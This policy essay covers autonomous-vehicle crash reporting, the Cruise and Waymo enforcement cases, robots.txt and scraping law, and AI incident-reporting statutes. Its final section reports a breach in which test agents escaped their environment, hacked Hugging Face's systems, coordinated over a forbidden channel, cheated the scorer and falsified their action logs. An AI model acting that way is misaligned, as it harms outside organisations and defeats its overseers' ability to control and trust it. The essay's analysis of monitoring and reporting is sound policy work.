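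In FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, presented the 2025 changes as a way to let companies "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process". He had been general counsel of Motional, one of the companies NHTSA served with the order in 2021. But in 2026 the agency refused the industry's request to exempt Level 2 systems, because reports about them had informed numerous investigations. It also refused the industry's request to count the five days as business days.

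The remaining cost is modest. NHTSA estimates that reporting will take 19,208 hours of work a year (down from 31,319), which it values at about $2.4 million. That averages about $22,000 for each of the roughly 110 companies it expects to cover, though those with the largest fleets will pay far more. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's safety work, and most commenters on the renewal in 2026 supported it but asked for changes.

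### What the counts leave out

Over the roughly ten months covered by NHTSA's first data release, which ran to May 2022, companies reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems and 392 involving Level 2 systems. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) forecasts 9,574 reports a year, made up of 5,425 initial reports on automated driving systems, 3,704 on Level 2 systems and 445 updates. The forecasts were made to estimate paperwork, but the agency says the Level 2 figure matches what it has been receiving.

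The increase doesn't show that automated driving has become more dangerous. Waymo alone had thousands of robotaxis by 2026. To calculate a crash rate, you need to know how far the cars drove, but NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, states that companies don't have to report their mileage or even the number of vehicles they run. A company with more crashes than its rival may have driven much further.

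Crash counts are also hard to compare between Level 2 manufacturers because some receive detailed data from the car after a crash, while others learn of a crash only if the owner complains. A manufacturer that collects better data may therefore report more crashes and look worse.

Several commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage. The agency replied that the order is an early-warning system for defects and was never meant to support comparisons between companies, and that it can request mileage once it opens an investigation. That is reasonable for finding defects, because if two cars make the same strange mistake, there is probably a fault however far the fleet has driven. But without mileage data, the public has no official way to judge whether these cars are safer than human drivers, and most of the available comparisons come from the companies.

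NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, again because of the burden. California has gone further on both points. Its 2026 rules require data on miles travelled, system failures, cars that get stuck, and hard braking. The braking data should catch some near misses.

### Cruise: the collision and the missing video

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the DMV's letter, as recounted in The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety*.

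Cruise later explained that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, to which it was programmed to respond by moving out of traffic. A human driver started the accident, and a careful person in the Cruise car's position might also have hit the pedestrian. But the car's movement after the collision was a failure of Cruise's software, and several regulators did not learn about it at first.

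DMV officials met Cruise the next day. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise told them that the car had then moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. Vice's *California DMV Suspends Cruise's Self-Driving Car License After Pedestrian Injury* reports that Cruise's spokeswoman, Hannah Lindow, denied that the company had failed to provide the full video at the first meeting.

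Even the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, Quinn Emanuel, described a company that knew about the dragging and did not make sure that regulators knew. Its findings, published in January 2024, said that more than 100 employees had known before the first meetings with officials. Staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told officials that it showed the dragging. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive them.

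Cruise also left the dragging out of both written reports that NHTSA's order then required, one within a day and an update on the tenth day. Employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, so the rush to meet the one-day deadline can explain little of the omission. One of NHTSA's later arguments for dropping that deadline was that companies get in touch on their own after a serious crash. The case weakens that argument, because Cruise got in touch promptly and its reports still omitted the dragging.

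On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so in effect it moved down two stages. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date, and the department told Cruise what it would have to do to get the permits back. Cruise then halted its robotaxis nationwide.

The measures that followed had different grounds:

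| Date | Authority | Measure | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of two permits | Both the car's behaviour and misrepresentation |
| November 2023 | NHTSA, on Cruise's filing | Recall of 950 cars | The car's behaviour |
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 penalty | Incomplete disclosure |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision for at least two years | Incomplete crash reports |
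| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred for three years | A false report to NHTSA |

The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, all for disclosure failures. No authority fined Cruise for the collision or the dragging. The injured woman received a private settlement, which the press reported as $8 million or more. Cruise addressed the fault itself through the recall, changing the software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash. It estimated that without the change, such an event, with a risk of serious injury, might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

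Only the suspension combined the two grounds, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The DMV left the permits in place on 3 October, when it knew that the car had hit a pedestrian but not that it had dragged her. It suspended them 11 days after receiving the full video. By then it had learned that the cars could behave dangerously after a crash and that it could not rely on what Cruise told it. If Cruise had given a prompt and complete account, the DMV might have imposed a shorter suspension or only limited the fleet, as in August.

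Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff the next month. It returned to some cities in 2024 with safety drivers. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM cited the time and money the business would need and growing competition, not the suspension. But Cruise had spent more than a year without a driverless service while Waymo expanded, so the suspension very likely contributed to GM's decision, and it harmed Cruise far more than the fines did.

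The case is strong evidence that a reporting requirement needs a way to check what companies report. Here the check depended partly on luck, because Cruise had given agencies different amounts of information and two of them compared what they had received.

### Waymo's recalls

Most faults lead to a recall, a much milder measure in which the manufacturer tells NHTSA about a safety defect and corrects it. For a robotaxi this usually means a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the recall. The cars generally stay on the road. By 2023 NHTSA had used data from the Standing General Order to encourage several voluntary recalls of automated driving systems, according to Walters and Watkins.

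Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, covered 444 cars, two of which had hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software misjudged how the pickup would move. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had opened an investigation a year earlier, partly because of reports under the order. The system is meant to get faults corrected after small crashes, before they seriously hurt anyone, and that happened in both cases.

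The school bus recall began with an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car failed to remain stopped for a school bus that was flashing its red lights. American drivers must stop for these buses because children may be crossing. The car hit nothing, so the Standing General Order did not require a report. NHTSA found out from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then sent NHTSA a letter listing 19 similar incidents, five of which happened after Waymo had assured the district in writing that it had updated the software. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district also asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school.

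Waymo filed a recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then set off again too early. When Waymo announced the recall, it also defended its overall record, claiming 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Even if that figure is right, it does not excuse a fault that keeps recurring around children.

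The software update does not seem to have fully fixed the problem. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin from January 2026. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the new software. The recall filing mentioned no collisions. Some of the later incidents may reflect a larger fleet or more attention from schools, but they show that the problem continued after the update.

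### From recall to freeway restriction

Waymo had similar trouble with roadworks, and this time a regulator went further. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025 and suspended them the following May, after its cars had driven into closed construction zones. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May. Waymo filed a recall and kept the affected cars off freeways until it had updated them. It began resuming freeway trips in Phoenix on 29 July and in other cities later.

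On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents at the Highway 101 site had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

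The restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It will last until Waymo corrects the problems, but Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets. The company also withdrew from freeways in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. It is too early to know whether these fixes will work better than the one in June.

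The freeway restriction is a good example of a graduated response. The DMV acted on the cars' behaviour without waiting for an injury, but only after a recall for the same fault had failed. It restricted only the activity that had gone wrong, whereas in 2023 it had closed Cruise's whole driverless service, after a worse event and with less reason to trust the company. The new power to set narrower limits also makes it easier to act because, as Ayres and Braithwaite argue, a regulator is more likely to use a sanction that fits the offence.

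The two faults also had different consequences partly because they happened in different places. Austin's school district had no permit it could restrict, so it could only ask Waymo to stop. The DMV could order it to stop, and did so within six days.

### Federal rules at the end of 2026

Federal regulators are removing some old requirements while they prepare new ones. In June 2026 NHTSA said it was dropping the rule that fully automated vehicles must have a manual brake pedal, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026).

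The government has also grown less patient with how these cars behave. In July the Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). The same month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was working on safety requirements for how the cars drive. NHTSA plans to seek comment on repeatable tests of driving ability, but this is an early step and a binding standard is probably some way off.

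The Standing General Order is temporary. The current version lasts until April 2028, and NHTSA intends to turn it into a permanent regulation, which would reopen the debate between the industry and its critics about mileage and near misses. The agency also wants national rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state requirements. Companies that run cars in many states would welcome a single reporting form. But if the federal rules also displaced California's permits, the country would lose the power that the DMV used in November, because NHTSA issues no operating permits to restrict or suspend.

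## Web bots: robots.txt, court cases and narrow prohibitions

Regulators wrote the rules for drones and robotaxis, but the first rules for software that acts on its own online came from website operators and the programmers who wrote the software. A web robot, or crawler, is a program that fetches a page, then the pages it links to, and so on. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes.

According to The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), some crawlers in 1993 and 1994 swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly, and others set off scripts with side effects, such as voting. Martijn Koster, who worked for the British company Nexor, became the main organiser of the response. His *Robots in the Web* (1995) describes a robot that crashed his server with 170 requests in a row.

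The first measures were requests to the people who wrote and ran robots. In *WWW robots should be identified*, Putz (July 1993) asked anyone running a robot to publish its IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet), so that he could separate robots from people in his records. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) asked programmers to consider whether they needed a robot at all, and to make it slow if they did.

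### How robots.txt works

In February 1994 Koster proposed that site owners list the areas they wanted robots to avoid in a plain text file, robots.txt, at a fixed address on the site. Koster (1994), in *Important*, noted that the major robot writers already favoured the idea. They and others on a mailing list reached a consensus on 30 June, four months later. Here is a short example of such a file:

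```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search/
Allow: /search/help.html
```

A crawler that follows the standard fetches this file and looks for its own name. The whole site is off limits to ExampleBot, because every address on the site begins with a slash. All other crawlers use the group marked with an asterisk. They may fetch anything outside the search area, as well as the help page inside it, because the longest matching rule takes priority. If a site has no robots.txt, crawlers may fetch everything. If the server fails when a crawler requests the file, the crawler must assume that the whole site is closed.

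Nothing enforces robots.txt. The server will send a forbidden page to any program that requests it, and crawlers choose their own names, so ExampleBot could call itself something else. In Brinsa's terms for agents, robots.txt is an instruction and does not limit access. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued a fuller version of the robots.txt rules, written by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. *RFC 9309* states that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". It advises site owners to use real security, such as a login, for anything that needs protection, and warns that listing a private address in the file reveals it to everyone.

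### Why crawlers obeyed

The norm still spread quickly and lasted for decades. In July 1994, *ANNOUNCE* (Koster, 1994) reported that most working robots already used the standard or soon would. By 2000 the major search engines, including Google, Yahoo and AltaVista, followed it. *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Illyes, 2024) describes it as a de facto standard for more than 20 years.

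One reason is that robots.txt took almost no effort to adopt, because it was designed to require no changes to existing browsers or servers, as Koster (1996) explains in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*. Crawler operators also benefited, because the file steered their robots away from the endless series of pages that some sites could generate. In the early years there were few robot writers, and they held each other to account in public. When one of them warned in October 1994 that his crawler would hit servers "fairly hard", Roy Fielding, another web developer, called this "just plain irresponsible" in an exchange preserved in *No Nasty Robots!* (Connolly, 1994).

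Search engines probably followed robots.txt mainly because their interests were close to those of site owners. Owners wanted people to find their sites, and search engines needed pages to index. A search engine lost little by skipping the few areas an owner had closed, and no company's business yet depended on ignoring the norm.

### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

Bidder's Edge was one such company, with 22 employees and a website where shoppers could search many auction sites at once. It built its database by crawling those sites, and about 69% of the items came from eBay. In 1999 eBay allowed the crawling for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a licence, but the talks failed. eBay then blocked 169 IP addresses, but Bidder's Edge kept crawling through proxy servers, which hide where a request comes from.

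eBay sued for trespass to chattels, an old legal claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property. The judge's ruling, Whyte (2000), in *eBay, Inc. vs. Bidder's Edge, Inc*, put the crawling at about 100,000 requests a day. By eBay's figures, this was between 1.11% and 1.53% of the load on its listing servers. eBay could not point to any disruption or extra cost that Bidder's Edge had caused.

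Whyte nevertheless ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay's auction database without written permission. He reasoned that if the crawling continued, other auction search sites would copy it, and together they might slow or crash eBay's system. He also made eBay post a $2 million bond to compensate Bidder's Edge if the order proved wrong.

Whyte acted on the harm that many similar programs might do, rather than the harm that one program had done. This reasoning suits software that is easy to copy, such as AI agents, but it depends on a prediction. Whyte had some basis for his, since other auction search sites were already listing eBay's items. However, a court could use the same argument against almost any useful bot.

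The ruling gave robots.txt some legal weight as a notice. eBay's lawyer Jay Monahan, quoted in eWeek's *No Bots Allowed!*, had compared the file to a no-trespassing sign. Koster told the magazine that site owners should be able to use the standard against abuse, but that using it merely to keep bots away from public content threatened the openness of the internet.

Whyte left unclear how much harm a site owner had to show. Three years later, the Supreme Court of California made the test stricter in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent thousands of Intel staff six emails criticising the company. The court held that electronic contact is a trespass only if it damages a computer system or impairs its working, or threatens to. It read the eBay decision as resting on the threat that others would send bots too, and rejected the idea that unauthorised use is enough. Trespass law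 in California can therefore help a site that faces large numbers of bots, but it offers little against a single bot that makes few requests.

### hiQ v. LinkedIn

A later case tested the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. hiQ Labs collected public profiles from the professional network LinkedIn and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn's robots.txt barred all bots except approved ones such as Google's, and its technical defences blocked about 95 million automated attempts to copy its data every day. In May 2017 LinkedIn demanded that hiQ stop. hiQ sued, and a trial court ordered LinkedIn to restore hiQ's access while the case continued.

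The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in April 2022, in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp*. The CFAA forbids access to a computer "without authorization", and the court reasoned that this phrase applies only where some barrier, such as a password, keeps the public out. A public web page has no such barrier. The court also described obeying robots.txt as voluntary. The ruling was preliminary, so hiQ only had to raise serious questions about the law, not win its case.

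*Once Again, LinkedIn Can’t Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, concluded that robots.txt and warning letters now seemed irrelevant under the CFAA, but that the effect of blocking an IP address was still unknown. The law firm Goodwin (2022) noted that site owners could still sue for trespass to chattels, although courts disagreed on whether it covers copying web data.

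LinkedIn had more success with contract law. In November 2022 the trial court ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the two companies settled, according to the encyclopedia article *HiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. The trial court's order, *HiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), describes hiQ as already dormant by 2019.

After the two cases, site owners could stop a crawler that threatened their servers, but they could not easily treat the reading of public pages as hacking. Neither decision made robots.txt binding, and litigation was too slow to settle everyday disputes. hiQ's case took more than five years, and the company went out of business before it ended.

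### Ticket bots and the BOTS Act

Legislatures acted on only a few uses of bots. In 2016 Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, after resellers used software to buy up tickets before ordinary fans could. This capability-specific restriction forbids getting around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or queue order. The act does not prohibit other uses of bots, such as checking ticket prices.

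The FTC waited more than four years to use the act. In January 2021, three ticket resellers that had bought more than 150,000 tickets agreed to pay a total of $3.7 million, according to Robertson's *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots*. The National Consumers League, a consumer organisation, counted the agency's later action against another reseller, Key Investment Group, as only the second enforcement of the act in nearly a decade.

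Enforcement has since picked up. In March 2026 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau named the act as a priority, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Signals Enforcement Priorities for Consumer Protection in 2026* (2026). On 27 July the agency filed a complaint against the reseller Elite Events, along with a settlement. The FTC alleged that the company had evaded purchase limits for more than 2,400 events, including a Metallica concert for which it used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets despite a limit of six per buyer.

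The settlement set a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but Elite Events and its owners will pay $300,000 because they cannot afford the rest. That payment comes to about $125 per event. The company bought its Metallica tickets for $50 to $270 each and resold them for $100 to $400, so the profit on a few tickets could have covered the $125. The settlement also permanently bans the owners from these practices, which may matter more to them than the money.

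People did much of the work at Elite Events. The company employed hundreds of buyers, many of them abroad, and gave them false account details, virtual credit cards and software to disguise their locations. The BOTS Act still applied because it prohibits evading a limit by any method, so it should also cover a reseller who gives the job to an AI agent.

Its effect on ticket buyers is harder to establish. Few cases could mean that most resellers obey, but Elite Events' owners boasted about their methods in a television documentary in April 2025, which suggests they did not expect the FTC to act.

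### California's bot disclosure law

In 2018, California passed a law on bots that talk to people, partly because of concern about automated social media accounts in the 2016 election. It took effect on 1 July 2019. The law prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California online with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. To break the law, the user must also aim to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

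The intent requirement protects parody accounts and harmless automation, but it also makes the law hard to enforce. A prosecutor has to discover that an account is a bot, find out who runs it, and then prove what the operator meant to do. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends mainly on California's general consumer protection rules. No public enforcement case under it is widely known. The law may have encouraged some companies to label their chatbots, but there is little evidence either way.

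The law would also not cover much of what AI agents do. An agent that books a table without mentioning that it is software does not deceive anyone about the booking, and an agent that deletes a database may not communicate with anyone.

### AI crawlers and the old norm

The shared interest behind robots.txt weakened when companies began collecting web pages for AI systems. A search engine sends visitors to the sites it has indexed, while an AI system can answer a user's question itself. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for letting sites set terms and charge for automated access, cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it did not. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and the searches that produce summaries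 may differ in kind from those that don't.

Site owners reacted by using robots.txt, a tool they already had. Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers grew from covering almost none of the text in large AI training collections to covering more than 5%. Among the most actively maintained sites, they covered more than a quarter. But robots.txt only lets an owner allow or refuse a crawler, not set a price or attach conditions. *terms.txt* argues that owners are now trying to use a statement of preference as a licensing system.

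*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) tested whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt, using two websites. One site's robots.txt barred all crawlers, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. The researchers recorded visits for six months from September 2024 and identified crawlers by declared names and IP addresses. Because some AI products fetch pages only when a user asks, they also prompted assistants to visit the sites. These included ChatGPT, Meta's assistant and products that used 23 different third-party crawlers.

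*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) compared how bots responded to increasingly strict rules, from a request to crawl more slowly to a ban on the whole site. Under a full ban, an obedient bot should fetch only robots.txt. Bots complied less often as the rules became stricter. Crawlers that analyse sites' search rankings obeyed most often, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, but individual bots varied widely.

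These results are better than AI companies' reputation would suggest. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt and that AI bots as a whole comply moderately. Some apparent violations come from other programs that use a known crawler's name. But a study that relies on declared names will miss bots that pose as ordinary browsers, so actual compliance is probably lower. The fall in compliance under stricter rules is also a bad sign, because many site owners now want a full ban.

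### When an agent fetches a page for a user

The disagreement about compliance is partly about which programs robots.txt covers. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around site owners' restrictions. Perplexity replied that fetching a page to answer a question a user has just asked is not crawling. On this view the agent is more like a browser, and anyone allowed to read a page may also choose software to read it for them.

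The original documents give some support to both sides. *The Web Robots FAQ*, from the Web Robots Pages, explains that browsers are not robots because a human operates them and they do not automatically follow links. An agent that opens one page on request does not automatically follow links either, but a human does not fully operate it. RFC 9309 defines crawlers as automated clients, which would include the agent, but its example is a search engine following links to build an index.

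Koster had worried about this kind of software in 1995, arguing that robots should not be given to ordinary users, mainly because there could be so many robots. A search engine's crawler at least produced an index that everyone could use, while a personal robot put a load on other people's servers to benefit one person. He and others persuaded some programmers to cancel their releases.

eBay took nearly the opposite position. In its talks with Bidder's Edge, it wanted the company to search eBay only when one of its own users made a query, since this would reduce the load and give more accurate results. Whyte also suggested that even if individual queries were allowed, Bidder's Edge had gone too far by making them repeatedly.

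Whether an agent makes repeated visits is a more useful test than whether a user asked for them. A single visit on a user's behalf uses about as much of a site's resources as a visit by that user, though the site may lose advertising revenue. The two are no longer comparable when one question leads an agent to open hundreds of pages, or when the agent logs in and buys something, as in the dispute that became Amazon v. Perplexity. A site can apply different rules to these cases only if it knows which agent is visiting and for whom. A robots.txt file cannot establish this because crawlers name themselves, so some companies now want agents to sign their requests cryptographically.

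## The Hugging Face breach and incident reporting laws in the United States

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, could not tell whose AI agents had broken into its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that agents had carried out from start to finish, and the company did not know which model they used. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had been taking an internal test of hacking ability. Three American states had passed laws requiring AI developers to report dangerous incidents, but those laws probably did not cover this one.

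### The breach and the first disclosures

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on Saturday, 11 July. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alerts, detected the intrusion within days. Staff closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing credentials and told law enforcement. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, after an alert about unusual credential use on its own network. The next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face's disclosure.

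OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion into its own network. Without Hugging Face's public post, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to work out where its agents had been.

The losses were limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the staff messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the models and datasets it offers to the public. According to OpenAI, its agents also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, but only read the contents of two of those accounts.

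By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of unintended behaviour by its models, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The notices covered more than the July breach. They included cases where models had bypassed an organisation's security and cases where models might have slowed or interrupted an online service.

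### What the investigations concluded

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents cheated to raise their scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through a channel they were not supposed to have, and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves.

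OpenAI also found fault with its own precautions. It already monitored agents' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in this test. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI also let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices working for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

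The researchers also corrected OpenAI's July account, which said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would disqualify answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer actually made no such check. Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them small.

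The investigation was fairly independent but narrow. It dealt mostly with the week from 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's report. AI agents, which the researchers call "often-unreliable", did much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the researchers say that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

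Several near misses preceded the breach. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert about the channel on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July the security team opened an incident after an outage and fixed part of the problem, but the people leading that response did not know about the channel. Testing resumed, and the agents reached Hugging Face within a week.

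### What the three states require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

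The report can be very short. The relevant section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. In this case, a report repeating OpenAI's first account of the motive could have stayed uncorrected after the August findings.

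These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymised summary each year, beginning in 2027. The public therefore cannot find out whether OpenAI reported the breach unless the company or the state reveals it. SB 53 also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, so Hugging Face could have filed a report too. Officials must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from anyone else.

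California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but does not face this penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline. Large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also set up an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and all three states define "critical safety incident" identically.

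The difficulty in this case is how the laws define an incident, not their deadlines. OpenAI went public two days after its alert of 19 July, faster than either California or New York would require.

### Testing the breach against the definition

A critical safety incident must fall into one of four categories. The first refers to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Category | Key condition | Does the breach fit? |
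|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the weights, leading to death or "bodily injury" | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk becomes real; the threshold is death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion in damage | No, the losses were far smaller |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
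| Deception | A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring | Possibly, but further conditions apply |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the deception category within days of OpenAI's announcement. It splits the category into three elements and finds each uncertain.

In July, it was hard to judge whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide anything. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task. The August findings make deception easier to argue, since some agents falsified their records. But they were trying to fool the test's scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer does not count as "controls or monitoring". Escaping the test environment clearly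 defeated a control, but the agents did that mainly by hacking rather than by deception.

The law also excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to draw out hacking ability on set tasks in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the exclusion arguably does not apply because, as far as they knew, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company. Their conclusion seems right, since a test of hacking does not test whether a model will deceive its developer. OpenAI could reply that it had switched off safeguards and prompted the models to pursue complex attacks, so the behaviour was close to what it had asked for.

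The breach probably fails the remaining condition, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Greater ability alone can hardly be enough to meet it, because most improvements in a model's abilities make the possible consequences of its actions more serious. Arnold and Llerena add that this incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the law is meant to address.

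On the other side, California's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both, although on far too small a scale to meet that definition. On 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that current models could cause a loss of control. An official could quote this against the company, but a possible loss of control is weaker than a demonstrated, material increase in the risk of catastrophe. The statement also came some three weeks after a 15-day deadline would have expired.

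Federal crash reporting for automated vehicles avoids most of this uncertainty because a company can easily establish whether an airbag inflated or a car hit a pedestrian. Under the state AI laws, the developer first has to judge whether its model was deceptive and what its behaviour implies about a remote catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object to requiring these judgements first, because reports are supposed to supply the information needed to make them.

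### Remedies, and the case for a narrow definition

Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about AI risks. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but an event could qualify without either. Unexpected behaviour, advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, and security failures would also be good grounds for a report. The July breach would qualify on all three of these grounds, and some of the warnings in May and June might have qualified as security failures.

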